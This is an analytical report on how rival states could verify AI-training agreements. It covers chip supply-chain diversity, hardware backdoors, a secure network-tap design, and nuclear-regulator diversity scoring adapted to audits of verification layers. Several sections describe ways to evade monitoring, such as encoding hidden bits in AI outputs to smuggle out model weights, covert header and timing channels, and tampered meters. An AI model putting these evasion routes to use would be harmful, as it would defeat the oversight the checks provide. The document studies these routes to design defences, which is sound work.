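A check that does not learn from data, such as an energy calculation, avoids the shared training behind these results. Suppose State A's most efficient chips need at least one joule for every 10^12 operations. A training run of 10^24 operations then uses at least 10^12 joules, or about 280 megawatt-hours, however State A disguises the pattern of its power use. A model that classifies the pattern might misidentify the run, but State A could evade the energy limit only by tampering with the meter or owning more efficient chips than State B thinks.

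The energy calculation cannot distinguish a training run from an equally large job for users. If State A declares the training run as answering questions, the total will look right. The classifier might detect the difference, and so might a re-run of randomly chosen segments, which, like the energy calculation, does not rely on a learned judgment. State B would gain more from combining these three checks than from adding a second classifier, because a change that fools one classifier would not necessarily alter the energy total or the result of the re-run.

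Screening data is harder to back up in this way. Inspectors can use a fixed rule to confirm that State A used the files it declared, or to search those files for known forbidden passages, but not to judge what an unfamiliar text would teach a model. Human review may be the best available second check on that judgment. Inspectors could read a random sample of the documents the models approved, including sets on which all the models agreed. If they read 300 approved documents and found nothing wrong, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the approved documents contained something they would recognize as forbidden.

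## Can rival states find or build hardware that is different enough?

Energy calculations, re-runs and screening models all need chips, and so do the taps, the meters and the computers that analyze their readings. If State B wants two of these devices to fail independently, it has to find chips whose designers, factories and tools have little in common. This is difficult for the most advanced chips because a few companies supply almost everyone.

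### Who makes an AI chip

Engineers begin with design software that turns a description of what a chip should do into a layout of billions of transistors. Kundojjala, Patel and Wong (2026), in *EDA Market Primer*, put the combined market share of Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens at over 85%. China's Empyrean is building an alternative. According to Envisioning's *Domestic Electronic Design Automation (EDA) Tools*, Empyrean made the first Chinese software to cover the whole design process, but only for memory chips.

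A processor also needs an instruction set, the list of basic commands it can carry out. Intel and AMD control nearly all the rights to x86, the traditional choice for servers. Arm licenses a rival set to companies including Nvidia, Amazon and Huawei. A third set, RISC-V, is free for anyone to use.

Lithography machines then print the layout onto silicon. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and Koopmanschap and Barten note that only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines. Very few companies own the factories that use them. Taiwan's TSMC earned 72.5% of the world's contract chipmaking revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026). Samsung had 5.9% and China's SMIC 5.4%. These figures cover chips of every kind, and TSMC's share of the most advanced processors is higher. But it has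 new competition there. Intel and Samsung both brought products of the newest generation, called 2-nanometer, to market before TSMC, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026).

AI chips also use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed right next to the processor. SK Hynix had 50% of this market in the second quarter and Samsung 33%, according to Counterpoint figures reported by SamMobile (2026). That leaves at most 17% for Micron, the only other major supplier. TSMC dominates the packaging that joins memory and processor, and Koopmanschap and Barten see no current alternative with comparable scale or yield. Buyers have the most choice in finished accelerators. Nvidia sells the most, but AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei all design their own.

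### Where two different devices meet

Suppose State B builds one analysis computer around an Nvidia accelerator and another around an AMD one. Different engineers designed the two chips, but the companies behind them are mostly the same. A Huawei accelerator has less in common with either:

| Step | Nvidia | AMD | Huawei |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Own | Own | Own |
| Design software | The three Western suppliers | The same three | Chinese tools, perhaps with older Western ones |
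| Lithography | ASML | ASML | ASML, older machines |
| Fabrication | TSMC | TSMC | SMIC, with TSMC for some earlier chips |
| Memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Samsung, Micron | SK Hynix and Samsung for some earlier chips; Huawei has announced its own |
| Packaging | TSMC | TSMC | Chinese companies |

Shared suppliers differ in how easily they could make two devices fail together. ASML could hardly put one backdoor into two different layouts, because its machines print whatever pattern the chipmaker gives them. If it stopped deliveries, however, State B might be unable to buy either chip. TSMC's staff handle both layouts and could alter both, but they would have to work out a separate change for each. Design software is more worrying, because one fault in it could affect every layout it produces, much as the altered copies of Xcode affected unrelated apps.

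According to NIST's *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025), an attacker is more likely to add a hidden circuit during design and early manufacturing, and more likely to spy on a chip's power use or timing once it is in service. State B should therefore look hardest at what its devices share in those early stages.

Hardware from unrelated suppliers can still share a physical weakness. In 2014, researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Intel showed that repeatedly reading one row of a memory chip could change bits in the rows beside it. They produced this effect, now called Rowhammer, in 110 of 129 memory modules, including modules from all three major makers. Each maker had packed its memory cells so tightly that they disturbed one another. Switching to a second supplier would have given State B little protection.

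### Easier to count, harder to diversify

Koopmanschap and Barten see this concentration as an advantage. If only a handful of factories can make AI chips, inspectors can follow every new chip from the factory to a monitored data center, and states can halt production as a last resort. Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, see it as a problem because concentration makes it harder to verify that nobody has tampered with the hardware. They also find that no single technique provides enough protection.

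Both views are reasonable, since one is about counting chips and the other about trusting them, but the two aims conflict. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that the window in which concentrated manufacturing makes controls practical is shrinking. It cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. If more companies learn to make advanced chips in that time, State B will have more suppliers to choose from but will find it harder to know how many AI chips State A has.

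The conflict is much milder for devices that don't need advanced chips. TrendForce's list of the ten largest contract chipmakers includes UMC in Taiwan, GlobalFoundries in the US, Tower in Israel and Nexchip in China, none of which makes leading-edge processors. State B could buy the chips for its power meters from two of these companies without making AI chips any harder to track. But the computers that re-run State A's training need accelerators like the ones in the table.

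### China's separate supply chain

China now has suppliers at most of these steps, partly because US export rules cut it off from foreign ones. SMIC's revenue rose 20% in a single quarter of 2026, though TrendForce attributes this mostly to consumer electronics, memory and supporting chips for AI servers. The Chinese maker CXMT's share of the ordinary memory market reached 10% in the second quarter, up from 4% a year earlier, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share*.

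State B could probably get enough accelerators. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its Ascend 910C accelerators in 2026, and a verifier's analysis computers would need only a small fraction of that. The origin of the parts is less certain. When analysts took apart samples of the 910C in 2025, they found processor chips from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, which Huawei had obtained before the rules tightened or through intermediaries. A buyer who chose the 910C to avoid TSMC could therefore still have received a TSMC chip.

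Some Chinese server processors are also based on Western designs. In 2016, AMD licensed its Zen design to a Chinese joint venture, which used it for processors sold under the Hygon brand. The first Hygon processors were so similar to AMD's that Linux developers could reuse most of the code written for AMD. A device with an AMD processor and one with a Hygon processor could therefore share many of the same faults, even though they would come from rival countries.

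Huawei's Kunpeng and Phytium's server processors are a better choice. They use Arm's instruction set, but each company designed its own circuits to carry out the instructions. A mistake in one company's circuits need not affect other Arm chips, though a mistake in Arm's specification could affect all of them, including Western ones. Loongson goes further and has used its own instruction set since 2021. But fewer outside researchers have examined its chips, so State B would have less evidence about their flaws.

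Export rules make it harder for the US and China to buy each other's chips. The US restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, and controls on chipmaking equipment keep out ASML's EUV machines. In January 2026 the US relaxed one of these rules by considering licenses for Nvidia's H200 chip case by case, so Chinese data centers may contain a mixture of American and Chinese accelerators. In May 2025 the US Commerce Department warned that using Ascend chips could break US export rules, because Huawei had probably made them with American technology. If State B were the US, it might need an exemption from its own rules to buy the accelerators that differ most from Nvidia's.

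### What national development adds

The best argument for having rivals build separate devices is that they have no reason to help each other cheat. Suppose State A's government has a 50% chance of secretly altering a device made by one of its own companies, and a 5% chance if one of State B's companies makes it. If State A's companies make both devices, a single government order may be enough to alter both, so the chance of altering both stays near 50%. If each state's companies make one device, and the two attempts are unrelated, that chance falls to 0.5 × 0.05, or 2.5%. This works only if State B investigates an alarm from either device.

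State A has the opposite worry, that a device built by State B's companies will spy on it. A second device does not reduce that risk, so State A would still want to examine both.

Engineers in rival states can still make the same honest mistakes. Fast processors save time by guessing which instructions will come next and starting on them early. If a guess is wrong, the processor discards the results, but the work leaves traces in its temporary memory. In January 2018, researchers revealed that an attacker could use these traces to read secret data, and that the flaw, called Spectre, affected processors from Intel, AMD and Arm. Competing engineers had all adopted a standard textbook technique, and for two decades hardly anyone had seen the danger. Chinese engineers learn from the same textbooks, follow the same international standards and often use the same published code and firmware. Developing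 hardware domestically therefore helps more against sabotage than against mistakes, and State A can exploit a mistake once it finds one.

A company's nationality can also mislead buyers about who controls it. For decades Crypto AG, a company in neutral Switzerland, sold encryption machines to more than 120 governments. The CIA and West Germany's intelligence service had secretly bought the company in 1970 and had some of the machines weakened so that they could read the messages. The Germans sold their share in the early 1990s, while the CIA remained an owner until 2018. Journalists from the *Washington Post* and the broadcasters ZDF and SRF revealed the operation in 2020.

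India and Pakistan, though rivals, both trusted the company with their secrets because it seemed neutral. The Soviet Union and China suspected it of Western ties and never bought from it. Later in 2020, SRF reported that Omnisec, a smaller Swiss competitor, had also sold manipulated equipment, so even a government that bought from both companies for diversity might have been exposed.

Ilhan and colleagues propose neutral third parties to verify hardware. After Crypto AG, State A and State B would want to know who owns and funds such a body, and to test its equipment themselves.

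Baker and colleagues describe testing a chip by removing its layers one at a time and scanning each with an electron microscope. A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, but a laboratory can save time by grinding many copies of the chip down to different layers. The process destroys the chips, so inspectors would test a random sample. If a manufacturer had altered 5% of the devices, a sample of 60 would have a 95% chance (1 − 0.95^60) of including at least one of them. The inspectors would still have to recognize the alteration, and some alterations change only the chemical impurities that control how a transistor behaves, leaving the visible layout unchanged. If the agreed design itself contains a backdoor, comparing the chips with that design will not reveal it.

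### Old chips and reprogrammable chips

Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem. They need to confirm that an object is a real warhead by measuring its radiation, but the measurements would reveal secrets about its design. A computer can compare the readings with a reference and display only "yes" or "no", but both sides have to trust the computer. The host fears that it will leak the readings, and the inspector fears that it will display "yes" for a fake.

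Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser of Princeton University suggested using "vintage electronics" for warhead inspections in 2019. They built a prototype around the 6502, a 1975 processor that powered the Apple II home computer, and tested it with radioactive sources in a laboratory. Nobody designing a chip in 1975 could have planned a backdoor for a warhead inspection decades later. The 6502 is also simple enough for people to check. It has about 3,500 transistors, compared with 80 billion in Nvidia's H100, and hobbyists have reconstructed its entire circuit from photographs. Its design mistakes, such as a jump instruction that reads the wrong address in certain cases, are well known, and programmers have learned to avoid them.

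State B could use such a processor in its power meters, which might take a few readings a second, but it would be too slow for a network tap. The 6502 carries out fewer than half a million instructions a second, while a typical data center link can carry 12.5 billion bytes a second, so at least 25,000 bytes would go past during each instruction.

Supply could also be a problem. Baker and colleagues estimate that precise monitoring might take one sensor for every AI chip, or millions of sensors in total. One sensor per server rack would be enough if the states accepted larger errors. If the stock of old chips ran out, a factory could make new copies, but its staff might know what the chips were for, so the states would have to rely on inspecting the chips under a microscope instead of on their date of manufacture.

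The same preference for simplicity applies to software. Linux has millions of lines of code, but Baker and colleagues point to open-source hypervisors that have only tens of thousands. Hypervisors are programs that keep other software separated on one machine. A security expert they interviewed thought one of these hypervisors would be suitable even for high-stakes uses after extensive auditing.

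For faster devices, Cankaya and colleagues recommend field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits the owner can rearrange after buying them. A saboteur at the factory does not know what circuit the chip will eventually contain, so they would struggle to prepare a backdoor for it. Stock exchanges and military networks already use FPGAs to record or filter traffic at full speed.

The protection is incomplete because some parts of an FPGA, such as its connections to the outside, are fixed in advance. The owner also needs the manufacturer's software to program it, and that software could add something to the design. In 2020, researchers in Germany disclosed Starbleed, a flaw in a widely used family of FPGAs from Xilinx, now part of AMD. It let attackers decrypt and change the instructions that set up the circuit, and it could be fixed only by replacing the chip. If both states'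 devices had used that family, they would have shared the flaw however differently they were programmed.

### The Secure Gateway Device

Cankaya and colleagues designed a network tap, the Secure Gateway Device, so that State A and State B never have to trust the same processor. It hashes the traffic and removes most of the places outside the hashed content where State A could hide a message.

The design depends on passive optical splitters, which are pieces of glass that divide the light from one fiber between two others so both states can watch the same signal. A splitter contains no processor or software that anyone could subvert. An optical isolator lets light through in only one direction, so State A cannot use its copy of the signal to interfere with State B's.

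Traffic leaving the data center goes through four steps:

1. **Joint coin flips.** Each state's own generator commits to a string of bits before either state reveals its choice, and the device XORs the two strings, so neither state controls the result. The device prepares a supply of these numbers ahead of time and uses them in a fixed order.
2. **Cleaning.** Internet messages have header fields that the sender can fill in freely, such as a port number. Choosing port 5000 or 5001 could signal a 0 or a 1, and at 1,000 connections a second this would add up to about 10 megabytes a day. The device overwrites such fields with the joint random numbers, since predictable values would make the connections easier to hijack. It also releases the data packets on a fixed schedule, because the gaps between them could carry a code. Through the splitters, both states can check that it used the right numbers.
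3. **Hashing.** State B's processor hashes the contents of the messages.
4. **Checking the hashes.** The hashes pass through a timing device that State A controls, which stops State B's processor from sending extra information in the gaps between them. A splitter gives State A a copy, so it can confirm that only correct hashes go to State B. Another splitter lets State B confirm that the timing device did not change them.

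State A's own equipment should reveal any attempt to leak its data through State B's hashing processor, and State B's equipment should reveal any change that State A's timing device makes to a hash. Each state can therefore choose its own supplier without having to approve the other's. This requires less than statistical independence, but each state still needs at least one supplier it can trust.

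The states also have to be careful about what they hash. A chatbot's answer often leaves the data center one token at a time. If the device hashed each token separately, State B could hash all 200,000 or so possible tokens and look up each token in the answer. Longer sequences are much harder to guess. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a specialized chip could guess sensible text of up to about seven tokens in a month, so they suggest sending at least ten tokens together or hashing many packets at once.

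The equipment looks affordable. A cluster of 100,000 AI chips might send out 320 gigabits a second under pessimistic assumptions. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that an FPGA costing about $4,000 could hash 410 gigabits a second with 13% of its capacity. State A would also have to keep a copy of everything it sent. A year's worth would fill about €22.5 million of hard drives, which is less than 1% of the cost of such a data center, and more efficient storage could cost considerably less.

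All of this assumes that the device is on the only route by which data can leave the data center. State A controls the building, so it could try to send data by radio, through the power lines or as changes in temperature. State B would need separate physical monitoring to prevent that. The design also does not limit hidden messages going into the data center, and State A could still run a secret computation there, although the design would make the results hard to take out.

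The largest remaining gap is in the AI's answers. State A could use the small differences that State B tolerates in re-runs to encode about 0.1 bits per token. At that rate, 200,000 chips producing 2,000 tokens a second each could leak 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. Faked hardware failures would leak only about a thousand bits a day. To close the larger gap, State B needs re-runs that match the original outputs exactly. Cankaya and colleagues note that the Chinese company DeepSeek published software in April 2026 that makes a large model's calculations repeatable, reportedly with little loss of speed.

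Nobody has yet shown that the complete device works in hardware. Cankaya and colleagues ran a Python simulation that handled about 39 megabits a second, while a single link at the edge of a data center typically carries 100,000. Other groups have built the individual parts, and some run at full speed, but security specialists have not tried to defeat the parts together. A first version would need only one AI server, an FPGA-based gateway and a server for the re-runs. Cankaya and colleagues expect it to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

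## How do nuclear regulators judge diversity, and would their test work for AI verification?

Whichever chips State B buys, someone has to decide whether two devices differ enough to count as two layers. Nuclear regulators have made similar decisions for decades about the systems that shut down reactors. State B could get a good list of questions from their methods, but not the probability that two layers will fail together.

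### One fault in every channel

A reactor protection system monitors conditions such as pressure and temperature, and shuts the reactor down if any of them goes out of bounds. Plants install several copies of the equipment, called redundant channels. When the channels were analog, the main dangers they shared were slow ones such as corrosion. Wyman and Johnson, in *Defense Against Common-Mode Failures in Protection System Design*, note that shared hardware failures are often spread out over time, which gives staff a chance to repair the first channel before the next fails.

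Software removed that protection, because channels that run the same program can all fail at once. The National Research Council's *Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants* (1997) concluded that a plant must redo its safety evaluation if digital parts could invalidate the evaluation's assumptions about independence.

### The method of 1994

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) commissioned a way to look for such faults. It is the work of Preckshot, in *Method for Performing Diversity and Defense-in-Depth Analyses of Reactor Protection Systems* (1994), and it has four steps:

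1. Divide the system into blocks. A block is the smallest part whose internal failures will not spread, such as one computer. Two programs on the same computer usually belong to one block, because a fault in the operating system could stop both.
2. Decide which blocks are different enough to count as diverse, and document why. Treat the rest as identical.
3. Assume that all identical blocks fail at once, in every channel, and that they produce the most harmful outputs that are credible.
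4. For each accident in the plant's safety analysis, check whether the remaining equipment and staff can still keep radiation within the legal limits.

The analyst repeats the last two steps for each set of identical blocks and never has to estimate how likely the failure is. For the second step, Preckshot lists six attributes in which blocks can differ:

| Attribute | Example |
|---|---|
| Design | One system is analog and the other digital |
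| Equipment | One computer has an Intel processor and the other a Motorola processor with a different architecture |
| Functional | One system inserts control rods and the other injects boron, which absorbs neutrons |
| Human | Different companies design the two systems |
| Signal | One system measures pressure and the other measures neutrons |
| Software | The two programs use different algorithms |

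Preckshot also ranks the options within each attribute. For software, a different algorithm ranks first and a different programming language ranks last, because modern languages have much in common. Buying from two manufacturers does not guarantee diversity, because both may put their own labels on the same circuit board. A company that is new to nuclear work may add diversity but may also make basic mistakes that an experienced company would avoid.

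### Turning diversity into a score

Plant owners found it hard to tell how much diversity the NRC would accept. They tended to rely on human diversity, which seemed most likely to get approval. Researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, working with NRC staff, tried to answer the question "how much diversity is enough?" in the NRC's 2010 report *Diversity Strategies for Nuclear Power Plant Instrumentation and Control Systems*.

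The researchers split the equipment attribute into manufacturer and logic processing equipment. They also renamed human diversity "life-cycle" and software diversity "logic", so that the list would suit chips without conventional software. This gave seven attributes with 25 criteria between them. They then described three baseline strategies:

- Strategy A combines fundamentally different technologies, such as analog and digital.
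- Strategy B combines different approaches within one technology, such as a microprocessor and an FPGA.
- Strategy C combines different architectures within one approach, such as two microprocessors of different design.

A spreadsheet turns any combination into a score. Each criterion has a weight that depends only on its rank. In an attribute with four criteria, the weights are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. In an attribute with three, they are 0.5, 0.333 and 0.167. The spreadsheet adds up the weights of the criteria that a design meets, multiplies the sum for each attribute by that attribute's own weight, and adds the results:

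score = (100 / 271) × Σ (attribute weight × sum of criterion weights met).

A score of 1.0 or more passes. In the worked example, an ordinary computer-based protection system scores 0.56. The plant's owner then designs an analog backup with parts from another company, and the backup scores 1.28.

### Where the weights come from

The researchers had no failure data to support these numbers. They took the ranking of the criteria from the 1994 method because nobody had revised it in more than a decade of use. They set the attribute weights by counting how often 15 existing designs and regulatory positions used each attribute, on the assumption that the most frequently used attributes work best.

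Those 15 examples cannot show whether diversity prevents more failures than careful development does, because all of them used diversity. The researchers left out the examples from NASA and aviation, which relied on mature development processes instead, and several others that did not use diversity against shared faults. That selection made sense for describing how engineers use diversity.

Some weights also depend on how many criteria the researchers assumed each example could meet. The 15 examples met the manufacturer criteria 15 times in total. The researchers assumed each example could meet all four, so they divided 15 by 60 and got a weight of 0.25. The design attribute also had a count of 15, but there they assumed one choice per example, so they divided by 15 and got 1.00. Two devices can hardly come from both the same manufacturer and different ones, so the manufacturer attribute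 could arguably have had four times the weight.

The passing score is the average of the same 15 examples, so some of them must fall short of it. The researchers checked the tool against two US backup systems that the NRC had considered diverse enough, which scored 1.07 and 1.24. This shows that the tool's results match the NRC's earlier judgments, but not that those judgments were right.

The spreadsheet can also give too much credit. If an applicant enters an "X" for "different approaches within a technology", the spreadsheet automatically credits 12 further criteria, including different companies, programmers and algorithms. Users are supposed to remove any credit that does not apply, but if they don't, that single "X" produces a score of 0.83.

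The NRC no longer decides cases by the score. *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), its current guidance for reviewers, warns that the scoring method "has not been benchmarked" and should not be the only justification for a design.

### The risk-informed alternative

Until 2023, if a shared software fault could disable a safety function, the plant owner generally had to provide a diverse backup. In *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures* (Dorman, 2022), NRC staff asked the Commission to let applicants use risk calculations, even if the result was a plant with no diverse automatic backup. The Commission agreed in May 2023.

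Under the new policy in *Revision of Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures* (Veil, 2023), an applicant can show that a shared failure is reasonably prevented, that the plant can cope with it, or that it is not significant to the plant's overall risk. A diverse backup is still required if the failure is significant and the applicant cannot show that other measures are adequate. The control room must also have separate manual controls for the most important safety functions, unless the applicant proposes an equally safe alternative.

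The NRC accepts risk calculations that account for an undiscovered fault by treating the failure it would cause as certain. The applicant calculates how often the reactor core would be damaged if the shared failure never happened, and how often if it always did. Suppose the answers are 10.0 and 10.5 times per million reactor-years. The increase of 0.5 is below the limit of one per million, so the failure is not significant by that measure. The limit for large early releases of radioactivity is ten times stricter. An applicant may instead use a failure probability below 1, but has to justify it.

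Testing is another alternative, but the tests have to cover every possible combination and sequence of inputs and every path through the logic, which is feasible only for very simple devices.

The nuclear industry has pressed for such alternatives because a second system costs money, needs maintenance, and can shut down a healthy reactor by mistake. The industry-funded Electric Power Research Institute reviewed two decades of events at US plants and concluded in 2008 that software had been no more troublesome than other causes of shared failure. One member of the public complained to the NRC that France was on its fourth generation of digital controls while the US was not yet on its first. The industry's trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute, responded to the 2023 decision within two months by updating its draft method, *Guidance for Addressing Common Cause Failure* (2023), and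 restructuring it to support safety cases, which are documented arguments that a system is safe enough.

Sceptics can point to the NRC's warning to its reviewers that some risk models leave out details of digital systems and of how they depend on each other. If a model does not show that two pumps rely on one controller, an analyst who assumes that the controller fails will still underestimate the damage. A record with few shared software failures is also weak evidence about rare ones, especially because most older plants have used little software in their protection systems.

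The rules are still loosening. Headwaters Wire's *NRC seeks comment on draft revisions to digital upgrade licensing guidance* (2026) reports that in November the NRC proposed removing wording that seemed to prevent plant owners from making digital changes to reactor protection systems under its guidance.

### The British limit on claims

British regulators limit how reliable anyone may claim a software system to be, however good the evidence looks. In a common position, regulators from several European countries, including the UK, advise extreme caution about any claim that a single software-based system fails less often than once in 10,000 demands.

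The Sizewell B reactor, which started up in 1995, has two protection systems. The primary system runs on computers, while the secondary uses magnetic logic elements called Laddics and contains no software. Either system can shut the reactor down in the more frequent kinds of accident. The NRC's scoring tool would classify this design as Strategy A.

Suppose a plant needs protection that fails at most once in ten million demands. Under the British limit, better software alone cannot meet this target. The plant also needs a second system that fails at most once in 1,000 demands, and a good argument that the two will not fail together. The limit prevents a designer from avoiding the problem of dependence by claiming near-perfect software, but it does not remove the problem.

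The limit also keeps claims low enough to test. By the calculation that Littlewood and colleagues used, about 46,000 demands without a failure would give 99% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than one in 10,000. State B could set a similar limit for its layers. If a layer detected all of 44 mock violations, State B could be 99% confident that it missed no more than 10% of violations of that kind. It could then refuse to credit any layer with a miss rate below 10%, whatever the supplier calculated.

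### An audit for verification layers

State B could combine the most useful parts of these methods in an audit with four steps:

1. **Name the violation.** Choose one kind of cheating and list the layers that could detect it without help.
2. **Look for shared parts.** If the failure of one part or tool could blind two layers, count them as one layer until someone replaces it.
3. **Compare the attributes.** Score each pair of layers twice, first on the suppliers' claims and then only on what inspectors have confirmed.
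4. **Assume the failure.** For each shared part that remains, assume that it has failed and see which layers still work.

The first two steps follow the NRC's guidance on when to accept diversity within a digital system. Each diverse portion must be able to perform the whole safety function alone. The portions must not share any power supply, memory, communication module, or engineering or maintenance tool whose failure could disable them all. The third step uses the scoring tool, and the last comes from Preckshot.

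State B could try the audit first on the attested chip logs and the network taps. Suppose the logging software runs on a small processor inside State A's AI chips, while the taps use FPGAs from another company. The logs record jobs inside the chip, and the taps hash the light signals that leave the building.

The second pair is two attestation chips from vendors in different countries. State B wants to install them side by side so that each confirms what State A's computers are running. One vendor advertises a programmed controller that checks software at startup, and the other advertises fixed circuits that check it again while it runs. But inspectors find that the "fixed circuits" are the same controller with different parts around it. Both vendors licensed its design from one outside company, use the same published reference code, and had the same laboratory test their chips.

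The points below use the NRC's weights. The last column counts only the differences that inspectors confirmed in the parts that produce the attestation:

| Attribute (weight) | Logs and taps | Two chips, as claimed | Two chips, as confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design (1.000) | 50 | 50 | 17 |
| Manufacturer (0.250) | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Logic processing equipment (0.644) | 45 | 45 | 19 |
| Function (0.600) | 50 | 20 | 20 |
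| Life-cycle (0.683) | 48 | 48 | 0 |
| Signal (0.867) | 43 | 29 | 14 |
| Logic (0.733) | 73 | 73 | 22 |
| Total | 319 | 275 | 97 |
| Score (total / 271) | 1.18 | 1.01 | 0.36 |

The two chips pass if we accept the vendors' claims. They seem as diverse as the logs and taps in five of the seven attributes, and fall behind only in function and signal, because both chips check the same software in much the same way. Most of their other points came from being sold under two company names. They lose the life-cycle points because one company designed the controller and one laboratory tested both chips. The only logic points they keep are for checking the software at different times. They keep 17 points for design because the parts around the controller are arranged differently.

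The logs and taps still score 1.18, but the score leaves out some things that matter. If both sign their records with keys from the same root-of-trust design, one flaw in that design could let State A forge both sets of records. The scoring tool doesn't deduct points for this, so the pair would pass the third step after failing the second. The pair can also fail the first step. If State A trains a forbidden model and never sends it out of the building, taps on the outside cables may have nothing to detect, and State B would be relying on the logs alone.

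### What the reactor rules do not cover

The operator of a nuclear plant wants the protection system to work, but State A may want the verification layers to fail, and it owns the building they are in. The NRC's rules allow a backup of lower quality than the main system, as long as it is reliable enough, and they often accept action by the plant's staff as a backup. Neither practice is safe to copy for AI verification, because State A would attack the weaker of two devices first if it could use the result against the other, and the staff on site work for State A. State B therefore needs to judge how hard each layer is to attack as well as how much the two differ. When the NRC's reviewers look at security features in a diversity review, they check only that the features do not interfere with safety, not how hard the system is to attack.

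An applicant for a reactor license has to show the NRC enough of the design to support its claims, or the NRC can refuse the license. But a chipmaker may refuse to show its circuits to a foreign government such as State B, which may have no other supplier. State B's auditors should then record any attribute they can't check as unknown and give no points for it. If two devices depend on suppliers that nobody can inspect, the auditors should also assume in the fourth step that those suppliers' parts fail together.

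AI-written code weakens the life-cycle and logic attributes, which depend on different companies employing different programmers. If the suppliers of the logs and the taps used the same AI model to write their code and tests, the auditors could withhold the points for different programmers, testers and algorithms. Withholding them all would remove about 50 points and leave the pair just below the passing score. The auditors would have to judge whether to go that far, because one model has fewer chances to repeat a mistake when the two products do very different jobs.

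For layers that use machine learning, the list needs another attribute for how the models' training was related. Two screening models should get no points for diversity just because they come from different companies.

These additions could change the audit as follows:

| What is different about AI verification | What State B's auditors should do |
|---|---|
| The operator may be hostile | Ask how State A could defeat both layers, and ignore backups that depend on its staff |
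| Designs are secret | Give points only for differences that inspectors have confirmed |
| AI models write the code | Record which model wrote each program and its tests |
| Models learn from overlapping data | Compare their training histories and measure the errors they share |
| Some suppliers refuse inspection | Assume that their parts fail together |

The audit would also need repeating, because a software update can give two devices the same library, and a supplier can change its AI model or factory without changing the product's name.

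### Why the score is not a probability

The scoring tool contains no information about which violations each layer misses. Two pairs could therefore get the same score even if the layers in one never missed the same violation and the layers in the other always did. A score of 1.18 rather than 1.00 doesn't mean that a pair is 18% safer or that its layers fail together 18% less often.

Ron and colleagues collected interceptor programs from AI coding agents. If a Rust program from one agent and a Python program from another had separate testers, the tool would give the pair about 70 points for different companies, people, languages and runtime environments. That is far from a passing score, but even those 70 points would be too generous for some such pairs, which failed on exactly the same inputs and so gained no protection from their differences.

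To turn scores into probabilities, someone would have to score many pairs of systems and compare the scores with how often each pair failed together. Reactor protection systems rarely fail together, so the data would take a very long time to collect. Verification devices have no such record yet, and State A might change its behavior as soon as it learned which pairs scored badly.

State B can still make decisions without a probability. Suppose its logs, taps and meters each miss 10% of violations, and their misses are independent except that the logs and taps share a root of trust, while the meters use a different one. If the shared root of trust is sound, 0.1% of violations get past all three layers. If State B assumes that State A has broken it and can blind both the logs and the taps, only the meters are left, and 10% of violations get past them.

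Before signing, the two states could agree on the highest miss rate they would accept after any single shared failure. If they chose 20%, State B could keep the shared root of trust without estimating how likely it is to fail. If they chose 5%, State B would have to replace it in one of the two layers or add another layer that does not use it. The NRC similarly treats a shared failure as certain, but it compares the damage with a published limit. Baker and colleagues' proposal has no such limit for missed violations, so the states would have to negotiate one.
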